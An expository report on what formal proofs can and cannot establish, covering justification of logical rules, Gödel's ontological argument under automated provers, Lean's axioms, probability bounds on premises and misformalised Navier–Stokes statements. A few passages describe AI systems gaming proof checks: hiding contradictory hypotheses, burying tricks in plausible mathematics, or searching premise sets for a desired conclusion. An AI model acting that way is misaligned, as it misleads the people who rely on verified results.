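A word that Arthur Prior invented in 1960 causes more trouble. *Tonk* has two rules:

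- from "A", infer "A tonk B";
- from "A tonk B", infer "B".

Together, the introduction and elimination rules for "tonk" allow any statement to be inferred from any other. If a word's rules give it its meaning, and people may use the rules that give their words meaning, then anyone who adopts "tonk" may apparently infer from the whiteness of snow that the Moon is made of cheese. The rules can even be used to support themselves, in an argument that Boghossian credits to Crispin Wright. Suppose that "P" is true. The introduction rule gives "'P' is true tonk 'Q' is true". If we stipulate that "P tonk Q" is true exactly when 'P' is true tonk 'Q' is true, then "P tonk Q" is true, and the introduction rule seems to preserve truth.

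Boghossian replies that "tonk" has no meaning. When A is true and B is false, the introduction rule preserves truth only if "A tonk B" is true, and the elimination rule preserves truth only if "A tonk B" is false. No truth table can satisfy both rules, so they don't define anything, and his account doesn't justify using them.

He later decided that this did not go far enough. In his half of Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning* (2003), he discusses an ethnic slur whose rules lead from "x is German" to "x is cruel". People who use the slur evidently do have thoughts, so one cannot dismiss it as meaningless, but nobody is entitled to the inference. He also invents a word, *aqua*, with rules that lead from "x is water" to "x is aqua" and from "x is aqua" to "x is H₂O". These rules may never lead from truth to falsehood, but nobody can learn that water is H₂O just by coining a word.

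Boghossian argues that *aqua* is a defective concept because nobody can have it without accepting a theory about water. A more careful speaker would say that if some substance fits the theory, it is aqua, which leaves open whether any substance does. Nobody can be careful about "if" in the same way, because stating the condition already requires the word "if". People who use modus ponens therefore have no alternative, and he concludes that they are blameless even though they cannot check the rule beforehand.

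This is a good defence against a charge of irresponsibility, but a blameless person can still be wrong. Boghossian leaves open whether an inference must be valid to pass on warrant. It is also hard to say which inferences belong to the meaning of "if". Philosophers debate whether to restrict modus ponens in arguments about heaps. A million grains of sand make a heap, and if *n* grains make a heap, so do *n* − 1, so enough steps of modus ponens lead to the conclusion that one grain makes a heap. Someone who responds by restricting the rule still seems to understand "if". The wider dispute between Boghossian and Timothy Williamson over what people can know by thinking alone has lasted more than 20 years, as Wright (2023) notes in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*.

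### Entitlement without evidence

In his half of Wright and Davies's *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004), Wright proposes that some warrant does not consist in evidence. He calls this kind "entitlement", and a person can have it without having done anything to earn it. His proposal does not depend on the meaning of "if". It responds to a sceptical argument, which he illustrates with the example of measuring a desk. The measurement is no better as evidence than one's independent grounds for thinking that the tape is accurate and that one used it properly. Sceptics apply the same reasoning to the senses as a whole, since any test of whether I am dreaming might be part of the dream. Wright is willing to grant that nobody can get evidence for some very basic assumptions, but this would leave us without warrant for them only if all warrant consisted in evidence.

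According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright later described the presuppositions of an inquiry as conditions that one could not doubt beforehand without also doubting the value of its findings. One example is the soundness of the rules of inference that the inquiry uses. Wright also rejected the idea that knowledge of basic logic must come from a special faculty of intuition, a subject he returned to in *Logical Non-Cognitivism* (2018).

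Someone who uses modus morons in an inquiry also presupposes that it is sound, so presupposing something cannot be enough to entitle a person to it. A natural further condition is that the person has no good reason to think the assumption false. The proof that the Moon is made of cheese is such a reason, at least for anyone able to appreciate it. *On Epistemic Alchemy* raises a different problem with Wright's proposal, which seems to make it too easy to turn an entitlement to accept something into a justification for believing it. The truth-table argument would be an example, since a person accepts without evidence that modus ponens is sound, uses it once, and ends up with an apparent proof that it is sound.

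### Closure and transmission

Whether that proof gives her anything depends on how she got her warrant for its conclusion. The principle of *closure* says that if a person has warrant for some premises and knows that a conclusion follows from them, she has warrant for the conclusion. As Wright (2012), in *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement*, points out, closure says nothing about how she acquired it. Transmission is more demanding, because at least part of her warrant for the conclusion must come from the argument. Wright's standard example of the difference is an argument about the external world:

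- My experience is just as if I had two hands.
- So I have two hands.
- So there is a material world.

If I have hands, there is a material world. Closure can hold here, since everyone with warrant for believing that she has hands may also have warrant for believing in a material world. But on the sceptic's account, which Wright takes seriously, experience supports the claim about hands only for someone who already has warrant for believing in a material world. She therefore cannot first acquire that warrant from this argument. The argument about the twins Jessica and Jocelyn fails to transmit warrant for the same reason.

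The truth-table argument would fail in this way if a person needed warrant for believing that modus ponens is sound before taking the step to line 3. If she may use the rule without any prior belief about it, the argument can transmit warrant.

*Blind Reasoning* uses a version of Carroll's regress to argue that a person can be justified in making an inference without first believing that it is valid. Suppose someone knows that today is the 20th, and that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. Suppose also that he may infer that she is playing only if he first knows that the inference is valid. Even if he knows that every inference by modus ponens is valid, he has to apply that knowledge to this case. He has to reason that if an inference has that form, it is valid, that this one has that form, and that it is therefore valid. That reasoning also uses modus ponens,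 so he would first have to know that it is valid too.

An inference needs more than validity to justify its conclusion. Boghossian imagines someone who infers, just from the fact that *x*, *y* and *z* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number greater than 2, that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* does not equal *zⁿ*. By Fermat's Last Theorem, this inference never leads to a falsehood, but a person who made it without knowing of any proof would still be guessing.

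The regress is a strong argument that using modus ponens doesn't require already believing that it is sound. The truth-table argument can then give warrant for that belief to someone who has always used the rule but never considered whether it is sound. However, it should not add much to anyone's confidence, because the argument itself uses modus ponens and, as Wright points out about measuring, a result can be no more secure than the procedure that produced it.

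### What a soundness proof can do

For people who already use the basic rules, a soundness proof is most valuable when it concerns other rules. Attempting the proof can expose errors, such as a missing restriction on the "for all" rule. Because the attempt can fail, success is informative. Someone who uses modus morons (inferring A from "if A then B" and B) learns nothing from a successful proof, because that rule lets him prove anything.

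A soundness proof can also reduce an unfamiliar rule to familiar ones. For example, the classical rule known as Peirce's law infers "P" from "if (if P then Q), then P". Few people can see at a glance whether it is sound. Suppose the premise is true but P is false. Then "if P then Q" is true, because a conditional with a false first half is true. By the premise, P is then true, which contradicts the supposition. So if the premise is true, P is true.

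A reader who accepts these steps has a reason to accept Peirce's rule. The warrant transmits without difficulty because she needed no opinion about the rule beforehand. The proof also shows why the rule works and what it depends on. Intuitionists reject the last step of the proof because they hold that refuting "not-P" does not always establish P, and they also reject the rule.

Someone who doubts one rule can therefore learn from a proof that uses only rules she accepts. But someone who doubts modus ponens in every application will reject line 3 of the truth-table argument, and by his own standards he is right to. Telling him that the rule is part of the meaning of "if" won't help, because he can deny it, and Boghossian concedes that any argument against that denial would use modus ponens again. *Knowledge of Validity* notes that defenders of rule-circular arguments don't recommend them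 for persuading such a doubter. They claim only that people can use them to gain justification for believing that their own rules are valid.

Boghossian accepts that a warrant can be genuine even if it cannot persuade a determined sceptic, and he thinks the same is true of our warrant for believing in other minds and an external world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers who write about warrant transmission now agree that passing warrant to a conclusion is different from resolving doubts about it. A longer or more carefully checked proof would not help someone who doubts modus ponens, because checking confirms only that each step follows the rules, and this person doubts the rules themselves.

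## What do the premises and axioms contribute?

Someone who accepts the rules and trusts the checker still has to decide whether to believe the premises. Deriving φ from premises A and B amounts to proving, without any premises, that if A and B are true, then so is φ. A checker can establish this conditional almost beyond doubt even if A is false. The third of the four conditions, that the premises are true, therefore needs separate evidence.

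A conclusion's dependence on its premises is easy to overlook in pure mathematics, because the premises are few and most mathematicians accept them. It is much clearer in a proof whose premises almost everybody disputes.

### Gödel's ontological argument

An ontological argument is an attempt to prove that God exists using only definitions and abstract principles. In the 11th century Anselm of Canterbury defined God as something than which nothing greater can be conceived, and argued that such a being would be greater if it really existed. Leibniz objected that Anselm had assumed such a being is possible without proving it. Gödel tried to prove the possibility as well in his own version.

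Gödel's argument is about "positive" properties, a notion he left undefined. The logician Dana Scott's version of it has five axioms:

1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

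The argument also uses three definitions. A being is God-like if it has every positive property. An essence of a thing is a property that the thing has and that necessarily implies all the thing's other properties. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there is necessarily something with that essence.

The proof first shows that a God-like being could exist. If nothing could have a certain positive property, that property would trivially imply every other property, including its own negation. The negation would then be positive by axiom 2, which contradicts axiom 1. So every positive property is one that something could have, and by axiom 3 being God-like is a positive property.

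A God-like being has only positive properties. If it had one that was not positive, the negation would be positive, and the being would have both, which is impossible. By axiom 4, these properties are positive in every possible situation, so any God-like being in any situation would have them all. Being God-like is therefore an essence of any God-like being.

By axiom 5, a God-like being has necessary existence. Since there could be such a being, it is possible that one necessarily exists. The argument's modal logic, which deals with possibility and necessity, includes the principle that whatever is possibly necessary is true, so a God-like being exists. The same reasoning works in every possible situation, so one exists necessarily.

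### What the computer confirmed

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo's 2014 paper *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* reports a computer analysis of Scott's version of Gödel's proof. They used the automated provers LEO-II and Satallax, along with Nitpick, a program that searches for small models of a list of statements. Nitpick found a model in which all the axioms and definitions hold, so they are consistent. The provers could not derive the conclusion directly from the axioms, but they derived each intermediate theorem and then the conclusion from those theorems. The researchers also checked the argument step by step in the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle.

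Philosophers had criticised Gödel for relying on the strong modal logic S5, but the provers needed only a weaker one, KB. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo conclude that the criticism is provably pointless. Their conclusion holds for objections to something S5 has and KB lacks, but a critic can still reject KB's principle that whatever is possibly necessary is true. In K, the most basic modal logic, Nitpick found a model where the axioms hold and the conclusion fails.

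Gödel's own notes turned out to have a worse problem, because their axioms contradict each other. His definition lets a property be an essence of a thing even if the thing doesn't have it. Being different from itself is then an essence of everything, since an impossible property trivially implies all others. For a thing to exist necessarily, something would have to be different from itself, so nothing could exist necessarily. But axiom 5 makes necessary existence a positive property, and the first part of the proof shows that for any positive property, something could have it.

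Gödel's manuscript had been known since the early 1970s, but according to Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, nobody noticed the contradiction until LEO-II found it automatically in 2013. They took a long time to understand the prover's output. Scott's definition includes the requirement missing from Gödel's, so his version avoided the contradiction before anyone knew about it. A correct proof checker would have accepted derivations of both God's existence and God's non-existence from Gödel's original axioms.

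### Modal collapse

Scott's axioms are consistent, but they imply that every truth is necessary, a result called *modal collapse*. Suppose it is raining in Vienna. A God-like being then has the property of being such that it is raining in Vienna. Being God-like is its essence, so being God-like necessarily implies this property. A God-like being necessarily exists, so it is necessarily raining in Vienna. The same argument applies to any truth, including truths about what people choose, so some read the collapse as an argument against free will.

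Because the argument is valid, anyone who thinks it might not have rained in Vienna has to reject one of the axioms or something in the background logic.

*Demodalising Gödel's God?* (Benzmüller, 2026) investigates which assumption is responsible for modal collapse. Odifreddi and Gomes had claimed that the collapse is built into any theory in which the positive properties form an *ultrafilter* generated by God. Roughly, this means that for every property, either it or its negation is positive but not both, that positive properties can be combined, and that God is what they all have in common. Benzmüller gives a counterexample with two possible worlds and one individual, where a property is positive in a world if the individual has it there. The individual exists and is God-like in both worlds, but it rains in only one, so the rain is not necessary and modal collapse does not occur. Axiom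 4 fails in this model because "being such that it is raining" is positive in only one world. Benzmüller also proves that whenever the positive properties form an ultrafilter in each world, axiom 4 holds if and only if modal collapse does.

Nitpick found this model. Benzmüller then wrote it out and proved the claims about it in Isabelle, with help from Claude on the formalisation, so the result no longer depends on Nitpick being correct.

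Rejecting axiom 4 is one way to avoid the problem. Srećko Kovač instead keeps all five axioms and restricts which expressions define properties, so that "being such that it is raining" no longer counts as a property. The assumption he rejects is part of the logic in which the axioms are written.

Axiom 3 also depends on a hidden assumption. Gödel derived it from the principle that a combination of positive properties is positive, which he extended in a footnote to any number of properties. The derivation needs that footnote. Benzmüller constructs a model whose individuals are the whole numbers, where "greater than 1", "greater than 2" and so on are all positive. For any finite selection of these properties, some number has them all, but no number has every property in the series. Gödel's axioms without the footnote all hold in this model, yet nothing in it is God-like.

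### What a believer or an atheist gains

Formal verification can make both theists and atheists more confident that the conclusion follows from Scott's axioms. An atheist who suspected a logical error now has to dispute an axiom or the modal logic instead. If he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a God-like being exists, he can give the five axioms at most a 1 per cent chance of all being true, because together they imply that one exists.

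What a believer gains from the argument depends on why she accepts its axioms. Axiom 3 leads quickly to the claim that a God-like being is possible, which critics say already amounts to the conclusion. If she accepts axiom 3 only because she believes in God, the argument gives her no new reason to believe, just as looking at Jessica gave no new reason to rule out her twin. The argument can transmit warrant if she has an independent reason to accept the axiom, but Benzmüller says his formal methods don't settle whether there is one.

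An atheist can also argue from a possibility. The other axioms imply that if a God-like being is possible, there is necessarily one. So if possibly there is no God-like being, then a God-like being is impossible. Given those axioms, only one of the premises "possibly there is one" and "possibly there is none" can be true, though they may sound equally modest. A checker would accept both arguments, so a reader has to choose between the premises on other grounds.

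### Where assumptions sit in a formal proof

Scott's axioms are easy to find because he numbered them. In a Lean file, assumptions can occur in several places. This example is about whether a bridge is safe for a given load in tonnes:

```lean
axiom strength : Nat
axiom steel : 300 < strength

def Safe (load : Nat) : Prop := load < strength

theorem bridge (load : Nat) (traffic : load ≤ 300) : Safe load :=
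  Nat.lt_of_le_of_lt traffic steel
```

The first two lines declare as axioms that the bridge has some strength and that this strength is over 300 tonnes. The assumption `traffic`, that the load is at most 300 tonnes, is a hypothesis of the theorem. The definition of `Safe` also contains an assumption, because it ignores wind and rust. An author who had no proof could write `sorry` in place of the last line, and Lean would give a warning but treat the theorem as proved.

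The axiom `steel` and the hypothesis `traffic` have the same logical role, since the bridge may be unsafe if either is false. According to Lean's reference manual, the command `#print axioms` displays every axiom that a theorem relies on, including those it relies on through other theorems. Here it would list `strength` and `steel`, but not `traffic`, which is part of the theorem's statement. It also would not show that `Safe` ignores the wind.

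### Lean's three standard axioms

Lean comes with seven axioms, of which three are important for ordinary mathematics.

- *Propositional extensionality* (`propext`) says that if two propositions imply each other, they are equal. Lean can then replace one with the other anywhere.
- *Quotient soundness* (`Quot.sound`) is for grouping objects together. If someone groups the whole numbers into odd and even, it makes the group of 2 equal to the group of 4. It also implies that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input.
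- *Choice* (`Classical.choice`) produces an object of a given type from a proof that the type has at least one, even if the proof doesn't identify any.

Together, the axioms of choice, function extensionality and propositional extensionality imply the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false. Lean's textbook derives it with an argument known as Diaconescu's theorem. The usual reference for defending the use of all three axioms together is Carneiro's translation of Lean into set theory. Ho (2024), in *Consistency of choice + fun ext + prop ext axioms*, asked for such a defence on the Lean forum, and Alex Best recommended Carneiro's thesis.

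A thread in the Zulip Chat Archive collects small theorems and the axioms that Lean lists for them.

| Theorem | Axioms listed |
|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2, by direct computation | none |
| 1 + 1 = 2, by the tactic `norm_num` | `propext` |
| Functions that agree on every input are equal | `Quot.sound` |
| Peirce's law | all three |
| 2 is a prime number | all three |

The two proofs that 1 + 1 = 2 have different listings because the command reports what each proof used, which may be more than the theorem needs. Intuitionists, who reject Peirce's law, can accept that 2 is prime but would need a different proof from the one in Mathlib.

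Lean's `#print axioms` command, which lists the axioms a proof depends on, is good at exposing unproved steps. In 2025 Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs in a paper about DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, were invalid. They relied on a bug in an old version of Lean, which could insert `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, without warning when a certain search tactic failed. Niels Voss recounts this in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), and says that `#print axioms` would have caught it. But he also recalls that in 2023 Jannis Limperg used code that interfered with Lean itself to build a proof of `False` that the command did not detect. Rechecking the exported proof in a separate program guards against that trick.

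An additional axiom is sometimes reasonable. Rute can imagine a proof that openly assumes, as an axiom, one important published result that is too hard to formalise. But he thinks every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. That rule seems too strict for a well-known theorem that experts have checked many times, and too lenient for a claim that is nearly as hard to prove as the theorem itself.

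### Contradictory hypotheses

The worst assumptions are ones that cannot all be true. Lean accepts this theorem:

```lean
theorem surprising (n : Nat) (small : n < 5) (large : 10 < n) : 1 = 0 := by
  omega
```

Suppose a theorem assumes that n is both less than 5 and greater than 10, and concludes that 1 = 0. No number meets both hypotheses, so the theorem never applies to anything, but it is still correct because anything follows from a contradiction. If n is less than 5, then either n is less than 5 or 1 = 0. Since n is also greater than 10, the first alternative is false, which leaves 1 = 0. The contradiction doesn't appear in the axiom listing because it is in the hypotheses.

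The problem is obvious in this example, but it would be much harder to see among 50 hypotheses about a financial system, or in hypotheses declared hundreds of lines earlier. Rute mentions that placing contradictory variables before a theorem is a simple way for AI-written code to make a proof look believable when it isn't.

A good test is to look for an example that satisfies all the hypotheses. For the bridge theorem, a load of 200 tonnes satisfies `traffic`. For `surprising`, no such example exists. In the same way, Nitpick found a model of Scott's axioms, but Gödel's original axioms have no model. An example shows only that the hypotheses could be true together, and they may all be false of the real bridge.

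### Adams's bound

Even sensible premises are usually a little uncertain. If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Writing u₁, …, uₙ for the probabilities that each of the *n* premises is false, we get

probability that the conclusion is false ≤ u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

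This is often called Adams's bound after the philosopher Ernest Adams, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) says Patrick Suppes established it first, in 1966. The same reasoning gave the sum for the four conditions at the start of this report.

Suppose that each premise is 99 per cent likely to be true. The table shows how likely it is that all of them are.

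| Number of premises | Guaranteed at least | If independent | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 61% | 99% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 99% |

Each value in the column for independent premises is 0.99 raised to the number of premises, so 20 premises give 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. The last column applies if the premises are either all true or all false, for instance because they all come from one laboratory that is either reliable or not.

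A lottery shows how the guarantee can fall to zero. A hundred tickets are on sale, and exactly one will win. The claim "Ticket 1 will lose" is 99 per cent likely to be true, as is the same claim about every other ticket. Together the hundred claims imply that every ticket will lose, which is false. The first 20 claims imply only that none of those 20 tickets will win, which has a probability of 80 per cent. The bound is exact here because only one ticket can win, so no two of the claims can both be false.

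Adams and Levine stated the general limit in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975). If each premise has probability ε of being false and the conclusion depends on all of them, the premises guarantee the conclusion a positive probability only if there are fewer than 1/ε premises. For ε = 1 per cent, that means at most 99 premises.

The bound depends on the number of premises, not the number of steps. If the rules are sound and the checker works, a proof of 17 million lines from three axioms adds no more uncertainty than a proof of three lines from the same axioms. This is an advantage over a long informal argument, where each step is another chance to make a mistake.

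Suppose someone takes the modal logic for granted and thinks each of Scott's five axioms is 90 per cent likely. By the bound, she should think it at least 50 per cent likely that there is a God-like being, and at least 50 per cent likely that every truth is necessary, which is the collapse. If she thinks the collapse is only 5 per cent likely, then to be consistent, her probabilities that the axioms are false must add up to at least 95 per cent, or 19 per cent each on average. Lowering her confidence in the axioms this far removes the guarantee that a God-like being is at least 50 per cent likely. She may still believe in God for other reasons, because the bound only sets a minimum.

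### Why the conclusion may be likelier than the bound

In most real arguments, errors in the premises do less damage to the conclusion than in the lottery. Premises can be false together, which makes the chance that at least one is false smaller than the sum of their separate chances. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, a bridge may hold even if its steel is slightly weaker than an engineer assumed.

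An argument can also have more premises than its conclusion needs. In an example from Adams and Levine, a telephone survey asks 1,000 people about their party, and 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 of the 1,000 are Democrats depends on every answer, but the conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats stays true unless at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. For "exactly 629", the 1,000 chances of error add up to more than 100 per cent, so the bound guarantees nothing. "At least 600" can be false only if 30 or more of the 629 answers are wrong. The average number of errors among them is 6.29, so the chance of 30 or more is below 21 per cent, because a 21 per cent chance would by itself raise the average to at least 0.21 × 30 = 6.3. The conclusion is therefore at least 79 per cent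 likely, however the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a billion.

The difference between 79 per cent and near certainty comes entirely from assuming independence. Adams and Levine point out that this assumption is inductive, meaning it needs support from experience. They call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but the premises alone do not guarantee its conclusion any probability, so that its support comes from an assumption of this kind. A proof checker would confirm that such an argument is valid, but the assumption would not be part of what it checks.

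Reducing the number of premises can help too. *Communications of the ACM* reported that Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta used the program Prover9 to validate Anselm's argument from its "admittedly dubious premises" and then to find a version that needs far fewer. If the remaining premises are unchanged, dropping the others can only raise the guaranteed minimum. But a single premise can be as doubtful as five together. Benzmüller derives God's existence from a single axiom, which he says in effect postulates it. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, he leaves further investigation of the simplified variants to theologians and philosophers.

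### The preface paradox

A careful author believes every statement in her book. Readers found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she says in the preface that this one surely contains mistakes too. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable. Makinson raised this problem in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), and philosophers have debated it since.

Makinson tentatively answers that each of the author's beliefs can be rational even though the whole collection is not. He admits the unwelcome consequence that the author would have to change her mind about something to make the collection rational, though she has no obvious reason to drop any particular belief.

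Probabilities make her position look less strange. If her book has 300 statements, each 99 per cent likely to be true and independent of the others, the probability that all are true is about 5 per cent. She can be confident of each statement and also confident that at least one is false. A problem arises only if she treats "99 per cent likely" as "true" and reasons from all 300 at once.

The preface paradox challenges closure, the principle that warrant for premises extends to their known consequences. Little can go wrong when a conclusion rests on one or two slightly doubtful premises, but a person can have good warrant for each of 300 such premises and almost none for a conclusion that needs them all. Checking the derivation does not help, because the writer in the paradox makes no logical mistake when she joins her statements with "and".

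A formal library such as Mathlib is in a better position than the author in Makinson's preface paradox. All its theorems rest on the same three axioms, so doubt about the axioms does not grow as people add theorems. Its definitions are more like the statements in the author's book, because each can be wrong separately. Mathlib's contributors could reasonably be confident of each definition and still expect that at least one does not mean what its author intended.

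### Adding up the whole chain

The sum for the four conditions had a single term for the premises. Giving each premise its own term, we get

probability that the claim is false ≤ u₁ + … + uₙ + m + c + r,

where *m* is the probability of a misformalisation, *c* that of a checker error and *r* that of unsound rules.

Suppose an AI system has produced a formal proof that a bridge can carry a certain convoy, and an engineer wants to know how much to trust it. The numbers in this example are made up.

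| What could be wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| The steel is weaker than the proof assumes | 1% |
| The convoy is heavier than the proof assumes | 2% |
| The model of how the bridge spreads the load is wrong | 3% |
| The formal statement leaves out something that matters, such as wind | 2% |
| The checker made an error | 0.0001% |
| The rules are unsound | 0.0001% |
| **Total** | **8.0002%** |

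The engineer can be at least 91.9998 per cent confident that the bridge will hold. Weighing the convoy might reduce the second figure from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which would raise the minimum to about 94 per cent. Running another checker could raise the minimum by at most 0.0001 percentage points. If she isn't sure whether a problem is a false premise or a misformalisation, she can count it as both. The total will then be too high, so the minimum will be lower than necessary but still correct.

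She also has to consider where the premises came from. If the bridge cannot carry the convoy, any set of premises implying that it can must include a false one. A system that tries thousands of plausible sets until one yields the desired conclusion may end up with a false premise that is hard to spot. The 1, 2 and 3 per cent in the table should therefore be her estimates for premises found this way, which may be much higher than her estimates for measurements that somebody made before knowing what they would be used to prove.

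## Does the formal statement say what was claimed?

The last of the four conditions is that the formal statement expresses the claim. A misformalisation is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the claim it is meant to express. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) ranked the risks in the same order as the engineer's table. After asking better-informed people, the commenter thought that a wrongly coded problem statement was more likely to spoil a Lean proof than a bug in Lean.

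### Why no proof can close the gap

A mathematician can't use Lean to prove that her formal statement means the same as the sentence she has in mind. A Lean proof can only relate formal statements to each other, so she would first have to write her sentence in Lean. She could then prove that the two formal statements are equivalent, but she still wouldn't know whether the new one means what she had in mind. Adding a third formal statement would leave her in the same position.

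If two people write the claim separately and Lean proves their versions equivalent, any mistake that changes the truth of the statement must affect both versions. That makes a careless error unlikely, though both people may have misunderstood the claim in the same way.

Someone therefore has to read the formal statement, which is usually far easier than reading the proof. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines, but the statement of the theorem takes only one or two. The theorem is that if *n*, *x*, *y* and *z* are positive whole numbers and *n* is greater than 2, then *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* does not equal *zⁿ*. A reader who knows Lean's notation can check those lines in a minute.

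Most research-level theorems take longer to check because they use defined terms, and a mistake in any definition changes the statement. In *Checking large AI generated projects*, Rute (2025) discusses a proof by the AI system Gauss of a strong form of the prime number theorem, which estimates the number of primes below a given number. The theorem's statement needs only one definition from outside Mathlib. For larger projects, Rute proposes copying the main theorem and the definitions it depends on into a short template, with `sorry` in place of every proof. A person reads the template, and programs confirm that the full project proves the theorem exactly as stated there.

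He also warns that code elsewhere in a project can change what a symbol means, so a theorem that looks right may be about something else.

### Small statements that go wrong

Even honest authors writing a single line can get caught out, because Lean's functions have to return a value for every input. Lean accepts all three of these:

```lean
example : (3 - 5 : Nat) = 0 := rfl
example : (7 / 0 : Nat) = 0 := rfl
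example : (1 / 2 : Nat) = 0 := rfl
```

In Lean, `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 upwards, so a subtraction that would go below zero gives zero. Division by zero also gives zero by convention, and other divisions round down. These are how Lean defines `-` and `/` for `Nat`, so they don't make Lean inconsistent.

But they can change the meaning of an innocent-looking statement. "If *a* − *b* = 0, then *a* = *b*" is false for Lean's whole numbers, because 3 − 5 = 0. "Some number *n* satisfies *n* − 1 = *n*" is true there, because 0 − 1 = 0. A statement that becomes true by accident is more dangerous than one that becomes false, because its proof succeeds and the author doesn't have a failed proof as a warning.

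Real numbers have conventions of this kind too, such as Mathlib's definition of the logarithm of 0 as 0. Naskręcki describes a project on the operation exp(*x*) − log(*y*) in which this convention would have given values to expressions that should have none. To avoid this, the project defines an evaluation that returns "no value" unless *y* is positive, so its theorems cover only the cases where the expression makes sense.

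Logical words cause trouble as well. The following theorem appears to refute Fermat:

```lean
theorem fermat_refuted : ∃ n : Nat, 2 < n →
    ∃ x y z : Nat, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧ x^n + y^n = z^n :=
  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (by decide)⟩
```

In words, there is an *n* such that, if *n* exceeds 2, the equation has a solution in positive numbers. The proof picks *n* = 0, which doesn't exceed 2, so the "if" part is false and the whole conditional is true. The author should have written "and" (`∧`) instead of "if … then" (`→`) after `2 < n`. With that one symbol changed, the statement contradicts Fermat's Last Theorem and has no proof, provided Lean is consistent.

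A formal version of an open question can be provable without answering the question. Someone might formalise "Is P true?" as "P or not-P", but this can be proved in Lean for every P by the law of excluded middle, without showing which half holds. Google DeepMind's library of formalised conjectures instead uses "answer if and only if P", where the solver is meant to replace "answer" with "true" or "false". A reader must also check the answer, because a solver could fill in P itself and prove only that "P if and only if P".

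### A million-dollar problem with a trivial answer

In January 2026, members of the Lean forum found several such mistakes in a formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow always stays smooth or can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

The LeanMillenniumPrizeProblems repository contained a Lean version of the Navier-Stokes question. David Budden said he was using it and claimed to be close to a Lean proof, but he had published no complete proof. In *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), a forum discussion, Tomas Skrivan suspected that the Lean statement was wrong. Mirek Olšák soon confirmed this with short Lean proofs.

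The repository defined a solution as lasting until a time T, which had to be a real number. For the flow to continue for ever, T had to equal infinity, which no real number does, so Olšák could prove that no solution lasts for ever.

Olšák could also prove that no solution ever breaks down. By the repository's definition, a solution broke down if no other solution lasted longer. But each solution came with a region of space where the equations had to hold. The definition suggested a default region without requiring it, so Olšák chose the empty region, where there is nothing to check. He could then get a longer-lasting solution than any other by adding 1 to that solution's T.

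Together, the two results imply that smooth flows never last and never fail, which is absurd for real fluids but correct under the repository's definitions. Skrivan worried that an AI system might find such a trick and hide it in pages of reasonable-looking mathematics. Rute expected the community to catch that quickly for a Millennium problem, but he was more concerned about minor theorems that nobody would examine closely.

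Writing a correct statement was also hard. Skrivan posted a new draft the next day, and it had a similar flaw. It required the flow to be *divergence-free* (no fluid appears or disappears at any point) at all times after the start, but it didn't require this of the initial velocity. Someone could therefore easily prove the draft's breakdown statement by choosing an initial flow in which fluid appears at a point. No smooth solution can start that way, because its divergence would have to jump to zero immediately. *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, the version in Google DeepMind's library, includes the missing requirement.

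Clay's own text also needed a correction. It originally omitted the requirement that, for flows that repeat in space, the pressure must repeat too. The institute later added this requirement in a list of errata.

### What OpenAI proved about fluids

Eight months later, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem with a Lean proof. The argument that followed was mostly about which question the proof answers. In the notation of DeepMind's library, the main equation is

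∂v/∂t + (v · ∇)v = νΔv − ∇p + f.

Here *v* is the velocity, *p* the pressure and ν the viscosity, or internal friction. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds the effects of friction, pressure and an outside force *f*, such as gravity or a propeller. Clay accepts a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
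| A | Infinite | None | Every permitted initial flow continues smoothly for ever |
| B | Repeating | None | Every permitted initial flow continues smoothly for ever |
| C | Infinite | Allowed | For some initial flow and force, no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for ever |
| D | Repeating | Allowed | For some initial flow and force, no smooth solution lasts for ever |

The force in C must be smooth and, along with all its rates of change, must approach zero very quickly at large distances and late times.

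OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository with the Lean files, lists proofs of C and D for every positive viscosity. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the example in more detail. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force sets it moving, and a shrinking vortex speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. C doesn't require the fluid to start at rest or its speed to become infinite, so a reader who checks only that the Lean theorem matches C has not confirmed those details.

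The force makes it easy to write down a flow that breaks down. One can choose any divergence-free velocity that becomes infinite, choose a pressure, and define *f* as whatever makes the equation balance:

f = ∂v/∂t + (v · ∇)v − νΔv + ∇p.

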